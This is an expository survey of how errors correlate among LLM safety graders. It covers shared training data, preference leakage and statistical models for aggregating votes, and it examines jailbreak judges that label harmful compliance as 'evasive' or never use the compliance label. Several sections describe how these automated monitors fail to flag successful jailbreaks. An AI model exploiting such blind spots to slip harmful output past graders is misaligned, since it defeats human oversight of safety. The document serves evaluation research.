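In their ICML paper *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) list shared pretraining data as one source of dependence between graders. They cite Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, among others, but neither study varied training data. Their method estimates a "coupling" for each pair of graders, which measures how strongly the two tend to vote together beyond what the estimated true label explains. They report the average couplings on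 three tasks.

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic graders | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Two Meta graders | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| Two DeepSeek graders | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| Graders from different providers | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

The paper describes couplings within a provider as consistently higher, but on summarisation the DeepSeek figure of 0.098 is below the cross-provider figure of 0.111. This may be noise, because DeepSeek contributed only two graders, so each of its figures comes from a single pair. The same caution applies to its high figures on the other tasks. On relevance, graders from different providers were nearly as dependent on each other as two graders from Anthropic or two from Meta. The difference between within-provider and cross-provider coupling is clearest on toxicity, the task closest to safety grading.

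Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared training data, post-training and architecture within each provider, but the table can't separate these causes. The couplings also come from votes without gold labels, so an error shared by nearly all the graders may have counted as correct.

### Rival explanations

At least six other causes could make graders err together. An evaluator could avoid some of them, but not all, by choosing graders from different developers.

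| Possible cause | Would different developers' graders share it? | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult items | Yes | Compare graders on items of equal difficulty |
| Wrong gold labels | Yes | Have experts recheck items that every grader "gets wrong" |
| Common rubric wording | Yes | Give the same rubric to people who have not seen the original instructions |
| Convergence with capability | Yes | Compare weak and strong models on carefully verified labels |
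| Similar post-training | Partly | Post-train one base model in several ways |
| Training on other models' outputs | Sometimes | Train one base model on different models' outputs |
| Shared pretraining data | As far as the data overlap | Pretrain one architecture on different data |

Question difficulty seems to explain little of the agreement between graders. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and difficulty explained a small part of the dependence in the nine-grader panel. Both results depend on how researchers measure difficulty.

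Wrong gold labels are a more serious rival explanation, particularly for the finding that accurate models make more similar errors. When the answer key is wrong, good models give the correct answer and are all marked as making the same error. Suppose models err independently on four-option questions, choose among the wrong options at random, and are scored against a key with 3% of its entries wrong. When two models are both marked wrong, their answers match 36% of the time if both are truly right on 60% of questions, 50% if they are right on 80%, and 73% if they are right on 90%. CAPA also rises, from 0.02 at 60% accuracy to 0.19 at 90%. A few wrong labels can therefore make errors appear to become more similar as capability increases, even when they don't. The effect is weak for models of modest accuracy, so it is unlikely to account for the whole trend.

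Rubric wording could affect every grader at once, whatever its training. On the items that all nine graders in Kohli's panel got wrong, about half of the errors were calling a statement a contradiction when most people did not, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the gold labels. The graders may have learned a strict sense of the word from similar texts, or they may have applied a brief instruction more literally than people do. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the number of effective votes, but the reworded prompts kept the label "contradiction".

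Rao and Callison-Burch had the same difficulty when they compared language models with the classifier Jev. On all seven datasets with ordered scores, the graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, the mean weighted kappa was 0.66 among Jev and three language models, and 0.31 between these graders and the labels. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, gave a result similar to Jev's. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected from their usual scoring habits.

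Shared training could explain this, but Rao and Callison-Burch list other possibilities. The graders may all have read the rubric too literally or been reluctant to give top scores. Human raters may also have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. This is plausible because the raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the graders had versions the researchers wrote. Disagreement among raters could also contribute, since where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The researchers conclude that they can't distinguish these causes with their data.

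They suggest giving the graders' instructions to untrained human readers. If those readers made the same errors, the instructions would be a likelier cause than training data. The Decider's disclosed training data does have one direct link to the three language models, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled some of the examples and one of the three models was the closely related GPT-5.6 Luna. The disclosure doesn't include the number of examples Sol labelled.

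The evidence on post-training is mixed. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between capability and similarity in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training makes models more alike. But it does not erase the differences between base models, the pretrained models from which developers build graders. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, graders that score responses during another model's training. They compared two that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom".

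Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two base models, Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings, and the difference in values persisted. They also found it in the base models before any post-training. The experiment shows that a grader's base model affects its scores, but Gemma and Llama differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, so the effect may not come from the data alone.

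### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether this makes graders favour the new model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of one base model, which they call a "student", on each set of answers. The three original models then graded the students by comparing their answers in pairs. Students of the same base model differed only in their fine-tuning data.

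The *preference leakage score* measures how far a student's win rate from its related grader exceeds the average of its win rates from both graders, as a percentage of that average. The result is then averaged over the two students. If GPT-4o prefers its own student 60% of the time and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The score can't identify which grader is biased, because the students' win rates add up to 100%, so a grader that favors one student lowers the other's win rate by the same amount.

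With Mistral 7B as the base model, the average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The larger Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern. The effect was large only for the two pairs that include Gemini. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely each grader was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation between grader and writer | Score |
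|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the grader's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of model-written text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which the effect vanished. The score fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the models' preferences between answers instead of copying answers, and the effect disappeared when the students only saw a few examples in the prompt.

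Style seems to account for much of the preference. In a rerun with a newer Gemini grader, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep their meaning. When asked, the graders could not reliably recognise answers from their own student models, so an evaluator can't rely on a grader to identify when it is grading its own student's answers.

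This experiment is good evidence that training data can change which models a grader favours. Two graders related to the model that wrote the data would probably both favour the models trained on it, and so agree for a reason unrelated to quality. But the experiment varied the fine-tuning data of the tested models and kept the graders the same.

### Experiments that vary pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed the question more directly in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining their own graders. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample drawn from one body of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

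The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On new responses, models from the same pretraining run agreed more than those from different runs. Two models from different runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models with the same architecture and data source can therefore still differ considerably. Yet all the reward models shared some faults, such as giving high scores to chatbot answers in a formulaic format. The researchers varied neither the web text nor the preference data used in fine-tuning, so either could have caused these faults.

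*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of sharing training data, using small classifiers that predicted outcomes such as a person's credit risk or employment. In one group, all the classifiers trained on the same people's records. In the other, each trained on separate records from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical in the two groups, but classifiers that shared records generally failed on the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the training sets grew, since large samples from one population resemble each other. If the same is true of language models, two developers who each collect their own very large sample of the web may end up with models that are only slightly more independent than if they had shared data.

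Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results when they tested shared pretrained models instead of shared records. In the image tasks, models trained from scratch failed together more often than those built on a common pretrained model.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied models under test rather than graders. It found that, in a public collection of small models spanning 25 pretraining datasets, the prompts on which a model failed depended much more on the individual pretraining run than on the dataset.

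### The experiment that would isolate pretraining data

None of these experiments isolates the effect of pretraining data on graders. An experiment that did could use three bodies of text. Two would be separate samples from the same source, such as general web pages, and the third would come from quite different sources, such as books and journals. Researchers would pretrain three models on each, with the same architecture, size and amount of text but different random seeds. They would fine-tune every model twice as a safety grader, using the same labelled examples and rubric, giving 18 graders. All 18 would label the same responses, including many harmful ones that experts had identified independently of the graders.

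The researchers would compare the error correlation of four kinds of pair:

- graders from the same pretraining run;
- graders from different runs on the same text;
- graders from separate samples of the same source;
- graders from different sources.

Researchers would have to compare graders of similar accuracy, since some training text may produce better graders. Wrong labels, difficult items and an unclear rubric would affect all four kinds of pair, so these could not easily explain a difference between them. If graders trained on different sources had clearly less correlated errors than graders trained on the same text, pretraining data would be a cause of the correlation. If graders trained on separate samples of one source had errors as correlated as those of graders trained on identical text, the kind of text would matter more than the particular documents, and evaluators would gain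 little from a developer's assurance that its dataset is its own.

Researchers could run a small version of this test at low cost by fine-tuning the public models that Chang and colleagues used. However, those models are far weaker than current graders and may all fail on items that stronger models grade correctly. To be convincing, the test would need to show the same result across several model sizes, preferably including models that can recognise disguised harm.

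## Whether dependence can be modelled from votes alone

An evaluator could try to build the dependence between graders' errors into the latent-class model instead of assuming conditional independence. Medical statisticians have worked on this for decades, because tests for the same disease often detect the same thing in the blood. They agree that the model needs some repair. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, which derived the hand formulas for three graders, concludes that those formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. Statisticians disagree about whether votes contain enough information to support a better assumption.

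### Three ways to relax independence

The most direct repair adds a term for a pair of graders. If two graders with sensitivities *S*₁ and *S*₂ err independently, both flag a share *S*₁*S*₂ of the harmful responses. The repaired model allows an extra amount *c*:

share of harmful responses that both flag = *S*₁*S*₂ + *c*.

If two graders each have a sensitivity of 60%, independence implies a 36% chance that both flag a harmful response, and a *c* of 0.12 raises that to 48%. An evaluator can add such terms for harmful responses, safe responses or both, but the votes limit how many can be estimated. Four graders' votes supply 15 free frequencies, and the independence model has 9 unknowns. Adding terms for all six pairs in both classes raises the number of unknowns to 21. With five graders, the model with all pairwise terms has 31 unknowns for 31 free frequencies, which leaves none to check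 the fit.

Another repair uses *random effects*. Each response has a hidden number *s*, which could represent how well its harm is disguised, and this number shifts every grader's chance of flagging it:

log-odds that a grader flags a harmful response = α + β*s*.

The model assumes that *s* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β is 0, the graders are independent. If β is 1 and a grader's typical sensitivity is 65%, its sensitivity ranges from 48% to 78% over the middle half of responses. The model adds few unknowns, but it assumes that a single kind of difficulty affects all the graders concerned.

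The last option is to add latent classes, for example by splitting harmful responses into plain and disguised ones and assuming independence within each group. Erosheva and Joutard write in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* that several methods for tests without a gold standard are based on random effects and mixtures of groups.

### Different models, the same votes

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) raises the central objection to all of these repairs. Assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates, and with only a few tests, comparing model fit may not reveal which form is right.

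Sometimes two explanations fit the votes exactly equally well. Suppose a panel's votes show three groups among 1,000 responses. Each grader flags 80% of the first 200, 30% of the next 100 and 10% of the remaining 700. The middle group could be responses with disguised harm or safe responses on alarming subjects.

| | Middle group is harmful | Middle group is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 20% |
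| Sensitivity of each grader | 63% | 80% |
| False alarm rate of each grader | 10% | 12.5% |

In the first case, the graders' errors depend on one another when the response is harmful. In the second, they depend on one another when it is safe. Both cases give the same distribution of votes, however many graders there are.

Models that differ in subtler ways are also hard to tell apart. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that ten or fewer tests are typically too few to separate the two main forms of dependence statistically. Larger panels and samples may help, though they wouldn't settle what the middle group is. AI evaluators can add a twentieth grader much more easily than doctors can add a twentieth blood test.

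Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) encountered the problem with real patients in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, when they reanalysed tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, on 320 feverish adults in Thailand. The tests were a bacterial culture and four antibody tests. All six models assumed that culture never gives a false positive. The table shows four of them, with 95% intervals for the sensitivity of culture.

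| Antibody tests are dependent among | Sensitivity of culture | False alarm rate of one antibody test (IHA) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (independence) | 61% (53–69) | 13% |
| Infected patients | 60% (52–69) | 16% |
| Uninfected patients | 74% (59–97) | 25% |
| Both | 67% (57–79) | 24% |

The model that assumed independence fitted the data worst. The model with dependence in both groups predicted best, but the other two random-effects models did nearly as well. An analyst choosing among those three could therefore report that culture misses 26%, 33% or 40% of infections.

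### How much a wrong model costs

The true values are unknown in real data, so Keddie and colleagues also simulated datasets in which they were known. Each dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, and five tests with a typical sensitivity of 65%. Four tests resembled the antibody tests, and the fifth resembled culture and was independent of the other four. The table covers the scenario in which the four antibody tests were dependent among infected people only. It gives each model's *coverage*, the share of simulated datasets in which its 95% interval contained the true value.

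| Model | Culture: sensitivity | Culture: specificity | Antibody tests: sensitivity | Antibody tests: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats culture as perfect | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Assumes independence | 95% | 8% | 80% | 95% |
| Allows the right dependence | 95% | 97% | 96% | 98% |

The independence assumption was clearly wrong here, but Keddie and colleagues conclude that it was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. Culture missed about a third of infections. A model that takes culture as the truth counts those people as healthy and their correct positive antibody results as false positives, which made the antibody tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points lower than it was.

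The one exception in the table is the sensitivity of the antibody tests, where treating culture as perfect gave better coverage than assuming independence. Culture almost never flags a healthy person, so the people it identifies are a fair sample of the infected. An evaluator whose expert misses a third of harmful responses but rarely flags a safe one is in a similar position. She can use the expert's flags to measure the graders' sensitivity, but should treat the expert as one more imperfect grader when estimating false alarms. Both uses require that the expert and the graders miss different cases, as culture and the antibody tests did in the simulation.

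When tests were independent among infected people, allowing for dependence reduced efficiency by at most 2%. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for it even when analysts are unsure whether it exists. But they had correctly specified in their models which four tests might be dependent.

### Finding the dependent graders

An evaluator who doesn't know which graders are dependent might fit the independence model first, then look for pairs that agree more than it predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this on 504,000 simulated datasets. Each had four tests, and only tests 1 and 2 were dependent. The usual check compares each pair's observed correlation with the correlation the model predicts. It flagged the dependent pair in 12.1% of datasets and wrongly flagged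 tests 3 and 4 in 64.9%.

A model that assumes independence can make the wrong pair of tests look dependent, because it explains high agreement as high accuracy. In one scenario, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so each pair would have agreed 82% of the time without any dependence. Dependence raised agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The fitted model almost reproduced this, at 86%, by overestimating the sensitivity of both tests. To fit their agreement with tests 3 and 4, it underestimated the accuracy of tests 3 and 4 and predicted that those two would agree 79% of the time. They actually agreed 82% of the time, so they appeared to be the dependent pair.

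The check flagged the wrong pair more often in larger samples, in 47% of datasets with 500 people and 80% of those with 5,000. It worked in some scenarios where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the dependent pair, because the model then fitted the accurate pair first. To recognise such a case, an evaluator would already need to know which graders were accurate.

Checking for misfit anywhere in the model was more useful. The correlation check found some misfit in 74% of datasets, and two standard tests of overall fit found it in 65% and 68%. In the rest, an analyst would have had no warning. The independence model overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst cases. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, they did so only 5% of the time, because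 more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested a more flexible way to model dependence. Log-linear models also have a term for each dependent pair, but add it to the logarithm of each voting pattern's frequency, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The simulations imitated studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, and included the hardest case from Keddie and colleagues, in which four of five tests are dependent among both infected and uninfected people.

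When the researchers specified the right pairs, the log-linear models were much less biased than the independence model wherever assuming independence caused bias. The log-linear models still needed a lot of data. In the tuberculosis scenario with 2,000 people, even the true model overestimated the sensitivity of two tests by about 7 percentage points.

When the pairs were unknown, the researchers included a term for every possible pair and used *shrinkage priors*, which pull a term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked about as well as knowing the pairs in the three scenarios based on real diseases, although the researchers had restricted the model to dependence among infected people's results. In the hardest case, where the model had to allow for dependence among both infected and uninfected people, only 78% of the fits converged on a stable answer, and about half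 did with 5,000 people. With 2,000 people, the usual criterion identified only 13% to 15% of the true dependent pairs.

In the HIV scenario, the independence model fitted the data badly, with a misfit score of 54 to 79 where about 15 would be normal, yet its estimates of accuracy were unbiased. In the example of disguised harm, the same model fitted perfectly, but its estimates were badly wrong. A poor fit is evidence that the errors are dependent, but fit does not measure how far the estimated error rates are from the truth.

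### Repeated draws from one grader

The cheapest panel is a single grader run many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same grader can give different verdicts on the same response. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tests whether these repeated verdicts behave like independent votes. The September 2026 revision covers 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, which decided whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. Every answer also had human labels.

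The 250 answers came from a balanced split, where about half were correct, and a harder split, where about a quarter were. On the balanced split, the correlation between draws ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 among answers with the same true label. By the formula for effective votes, ten draws were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More draws would hardly help, since doubling them to twenty would raise the number of effective votes from 1.116 to 1.123 for the most consistent grader under the standard prompt.

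A standard latent-class model wrongly treats this consistency as accuracy. If a grader erred independently on 15% of draws, ten draws on the same answer would be unanimous only about 20% of the time. When nearly all answers get ten identical verdicts, the model fits the data only if its estimated error rates are close to zero. In all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and split, it underestimated the sum of the two error rates, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, did not contain the true value in any of the 42 combinations.

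Zhang and Martinez replace conditional independence with a *beta-binomial* model, in which each answer has its own probability of acceptance and draws are independent only given that probability. These probabilities average to the false acceptance rate among wrong answers and to the true acceptance rate among correct ones. Zhang and Martinez assume that the probabilities in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and add one parameter for the correlation between draws.

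Estimating that correlation requires at least five draws per answer. Four draws give four free frequencies for four unknowns, but sometimes two different solutions fit those frequencies exactly, as in this example from the proof.

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15% | 38% |
| Correct answers rejected | 10% | 5% |
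| Correlation between draws | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Both solutions predict that the grader will accept 43% of answers on all four draws and 37% on none. A fifth draw could in principle distinguish the two solutions, but the difference may be too small to detect in a modest sample.

The next table compares the two models on real judgments. Both were fitted without human labels, which were used only to score the models.

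| | Balanced split: independence | Balanced split: beta-binomial | Harder split: independence | Harder split: beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, share of correct answers | 62% | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| Coverage, false acceptance rate | 0% | 90% | 0% | 57% |
| Coverage, false rejection rate | 24% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Average width of interval, false acceptance rate | 4 points | 53 points | 6 points | 38 points |

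The beta-binomial model is a clear improvement, but its better coverage comes largely from much wider intervals. An interval 53 points wide could run from 5% to 58%, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but is little help in deciding whether to use a grader.

Most of the failures on the harder split came from seven settings in which the grader had to judge without the reference answer. There it accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones, so *J*, its sensitivity minus its false alarm rate, was zero or negative, which violates the model's assumption that *J* is positive. In the other 14 settings on that split, coverage was 86% for false acceptance and 100% for false rejection. The error in the estimated share of correct answers also varied with *J*, averaging 3 points where *J* exceeded 0.8 and 34 points where it was below 0.2. Zhang and Martinez therefore advise estimating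 *J* from a small labelled sample before relying on votes.

Strong correlation can make the beta-binomial model greatly underestimate error rates, even when the model is exactly right. In simulations with ten draws per answer and error rates that summed to 25%, it underestimated the sum by about 2 percentage points at a correlation of 0.5, 10 points at 0.75 and 19 points at 0.9. On the balanced split with the standard prompt, six of the seven graders had correlations above 0.7. The simulations used a different fitting method from the main study, so the size of the underestimates may not carry over.

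A grader may also make the same error on every draw. If it passes a disguised set of harmful instructions on all ten draws, its votes on that response are the same as its votes on a harmless recipe. The beta-binomial model allows for such errors, because its curve for harmful responses can include some that the grader almost never flags. But it estimates how many there are from the shape of the curve, which it fits partly to responses that received mixed votes, and errors made on every draw may not follow that curve. If the correlation is exactly 1, all ten draws agree on every response, and no number of draws can identify the error rates. The model also covers only one grader at a time, so it can't measure errors shared by different graders.

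### Couplings between different graders

Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence between different graders, using the same couplings that they compared within and between providers. Their Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, but for yes-or-no votes it has the same form as the log-linear models with pairwise terms. Write *v* = 1 if a grader flags a response and 0 if it doesn't. Within each class,

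log-probability of a voting pattern = constant + sum of *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + sum over pairs of *w*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ.

Here *h*ⱼ is grader *j*'s own tendency to flag, and *w*ⱼₖ is the coupling between graders *j* and *k*. The model replaces conditional independence with the assumption that all remaining dependence comes from these pairwise couplings.

If the couplings are the same for harmful and safe responses, the best rule for combining votes is still a weighted vote, with the weights adjusted for redundancy. If the couplings differ, agreement between two graders is also evidence about whether the response is harmful, so the best rule also includes a term for each pair of graders.

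The paper proves that methods which assume independence can keep failing however many graders the panel has. Its second theorem covers the following example. On four-fifths of harmful responses, about 83% of the panel flags the response, and on the other fifth only 17% does. On safe responses, 30% does. Each grader has a sensitivity of about 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so every grader beats chance. A method that assumes independence and is given these exact rates classifies a response as harmful when about half the panel or more flags it. As the panel grows, it still misses the fifth of harmful responses that only 17% of the panel flags.

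A rule that used the true distribution would make almost no errors in a large panel. But it would call a response harmful if 83% or 17% of graders flagged it and safe if 30% did, so fewer flags would sometimes count as evidence of harm. An evaluator would want gold labels before adopting this rule, since the responses with the fewest flags could just as well be the safest. The theorem proves that assuming independence can waste information, but not that an evaluator could recover that information from votes alone.

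The researchers fitted the models to unlabelled votes from six graders and used gold labels only to measure accuracy on test items. The graders judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was factually correct.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
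| Ising model, same couplings in both classes | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Gains of 7 or 8 points over the weighted vote are substantial, and larger than most of the gains from weighting in the panel of nine graders. They are evidence that votes contain usable information about dependence. However, they measure how often the combined label is right, not whether the estimated error rates are right, and the comparison doesn't include the best single grader. Balasubramanian and colleagues also note that their theorems cover the ideal rule under the true model, but not yet the procedure for fitting that model. This gap is worth taking seriously because log-linear models with every pairwise term in both classes converged poorly.

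### Separating quality from shared habits

*CARE* (confounder-aware aggregation for reliable LLM evaluation) addresses graders that give higher scores for the same irrelevant features, such as length or formal writing. It models each score as a combination of the answer's true quality and one or more hidden *confounders* that affect several graders at once. It therefore replaces the assumption that scores are independent given quality with a weaker one, that they are independent given both quality and the confounders.

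CARE separates quality from the confounders without gold labels, which is provably possible under its assumptions. On 12 public benchmarks, covering scores, yes-or-no labels and choices between two answers, it reduced the error of the combined verdict by up to 26.8%. That is the best result, so the typical gain was smaller. If the 26.8% is a relative reduction, a panel wrong on 20% of items would be wrong on 14.6%.

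Any method of this kind needs a rule for deciding which hidden factor is quality. One such rule is to choose the stronger factor, which works if graders reward correctness strongly and length weakly. But if they all respond more to a confident tone than to correctness, the rule will select tone, and the scores would look much the same as in the first case.

### Which assumptions votes can test

Every one of these methods needs an assumption from outside the votes. Three graders voting yes or no produce eight patterns, from all three flagging a response to none. If the graders' errors can depend on each other in any way, the share of harmful responses within each pattern could be anything from 0% to 100%. Any set of eight shares fits the observed votes exactly, and the prevalence of harmful responses and each grader's error rates can be calculated from it. A dependence model is a rule for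 choosing these shares. The most important share for safety is the one for responses that nobody flagged.

Votes can show that a particular rule fails, because most rules also restrict how often each pattern should occur.

| Assumption | Can votes test it? |
|---|---|
| Two classes with independent errors explain the votes | Yes, with at least four graders, but a good fit doesn't prove it |
| A particular pair of graders is dependent | Not reliably |
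| Dependence comes from a range of difficulty and not from a few distinct groups | Rarely, with ten graders or fewer |
| The graders beat chance | No |
| The group that the model calls harmful is harmful | No |
| No error is common to all the graders | No |

The last three assumptions are about the true labels, so they can be tested with gold labels, and a small number may be enough. In the example with three groups, an expert could read 50 responses that about 30% of a large panel had voted "harmful". If nearly all of these responses were harmful, the graders' sensitivity would be about 63%, and if nearly all were safe, it would be about 80%.

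## Why agreement can hide failures on harmful responses

Agreement figures usually cover every response in an evaluation, but a safety evaluator mainly needs to know how graders judge the harmful ones. If 2% of responses are harmful, a grader that misses all of them loses only two percentage points of overall accuracy.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human majority labels on 596 responses, about 270 of them harmful. In the last column below, only the share of harmful responses changes, while each grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same.

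| Grader | Sensitivity | Accuracy on the 596 responses | Accuracy if 2% were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 90% | 84.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 77% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 62% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 57% | 97.5% |

When harm is rare, the ranking reverses completely, and the grader that misses 94% of harmful responses looks the most accurate. Kappa would not restore the right order either, because at 2% prevalence Qwen2.5-7B would have the highest kappa (0.20), ahead of the HarmBench classifier (0.17), which raises many more false alarms. The classifier may have had an advantage on this dataset, which HarmBench's developers built to validate it. The other three graders are small general-purpose models.

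A pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern on 54 responses. The grader matched 72.2% of the safety labels but missed all 11 responses labelled as risky. A grader that always gave the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The sample is tiny, and one person wrote both the test items and the labels.

### A grader that never used the compliance label

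*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) provides a larger example. It uses four sets of 900 responses to jailbreak attempts, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. Each set combines 100 harmful requests with nine ways of presenting them. Qwen2.5 7B generated the responses in set A, and Gemma 3 12B generated those in set B. Set C used new requests, and set D used another model, Phi-4-mini.

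The rubric has four labels:

- *refuse*: the model declines;
- *evasive*: it doesn't decline, but gives no usable harmful detail;
- *comply*: it gives the harmful information in a specific and usable form;
- *gibberish*: the text is incoherent.

Eight graders from five organisations labelled sets A and B. Six of them and two others labelled sets C and D. Bin Safi compared the graders with the majority verdict from three runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as a reference but is not a gold label.

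| Grader | Set A: agreement with reference | Set A: labelled "comply" | Set B: agreement with reference | Set B: labelled "comply" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 1.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.7% | 1.7% | 73.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6% | 7.1% | 83.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 12.2% | 87.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reference | 16.9% | reference | 14.2% |
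| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 22.0% | 84.4% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 22.7% | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.8% | 24.8% | 87.3% | 18.2% |

On set B, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of responses, with a kappa of 0.451, but labeled no responses "comply". The reference gave that label to 128 responses. A developer who used only Llama 3.1 8B would have concluded that no jailbreak worked.

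Refusals account for most of the agreement. The reference labelled 644 of the 900 responses as refusals, so a grader that always answered "refuse" would have agreed with it 71.6% of the time. The published counts imply that Llama 3.1 8B matched about 98% of the reference's refusal labels but only about 27% of its other labels.

The kappa of 0.451 is also misleading because it covers all four labels. If the question is only whether the model complied, the two graders agree on 85.8% of responses, but their kappa is exactly 0. An evaluator who reports kappa for a rubric with several labels should also calculate it for the harmful label alone.

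The highest compliance rate reported by a grader was 25 times the lowest on set A. On set B it was 22 times the lowest, excluding Llama 3.1 8B, which reported a rate of zero. The graders differed much less on how often the tested model failed to refuse, with the highest rate less than twice the lowest on either set. Graders that agreed with the reference about equally often could still report different compliance rates. On set B, agreement was 83.2% for Qwen3 8B and 84.4% for Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 5 reported more than three times as much compliance.

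The three smallest graders mostly labelled compliant responses as evasive. Of the 152 responses in set A that the reference labelled "comply", Gemma 2 9B labelled 137 as evasive and Llama 3.1 8B labelled 118 as evasive. Bin Safi suggests that these graders react to the form of an answer. The rubric lists fiction and educational overviews as typical forms of evasion, although it also requires graders to judge substance. A grader that relies too much on form would therefore label a harmful answer as evasive if it were written as a story.

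This explanation fits the data, but Bin Safi did not test it by changing the graders' instructions. The graders had to answer with a single word, and the study included no yes-or-no rubrics or classifiers trained for safety grading. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since gpt-oss-20b reported slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

### Counting labels by class

An evaluator can detect this fault without gold labels by counting how often each grader used each label. Even with one grader, 180 "evasive" labels and no "comply" labels are a good reason to read some of the responses labeled "evasive".

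When there are several graders, Bin Safi flags a grader that uses a label at most a third as often as a comparison grader, provided that some grader gives that label to at least 10% of responses. To keep one unusual grader from setting the standard, the rule uses the second-highest count among the comparison graders. Each of these must also agree with the reference more often than a grader that always gives the reference's most common label.

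On set A, the second-highest "comply" count is 204, from gpt-oss-120b, so the limit is 68. The rule flags Qwen3 8B, which used the label 64 times, Gemma 2 9B (15 times) and Llama 3.1 8B (9 times). Llama 3.3 70B used it 110 times and passes. The safeguards matter because another small model, ALLaM 2 7B, labelled 435 responses "comply". If the rule had used that count, the limit would have been 145, and Llama 3.3 70B would have been flagged too.

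The rule flagged the same three graders on sets A, B and C. It also flagged Mistral 7B, which Bin Safi had held back as a test, on both sets that Mistral 7B labelled. But the result for Qwen3 8B on set A was close, and would have changed with a limit of 30% instead of a third.

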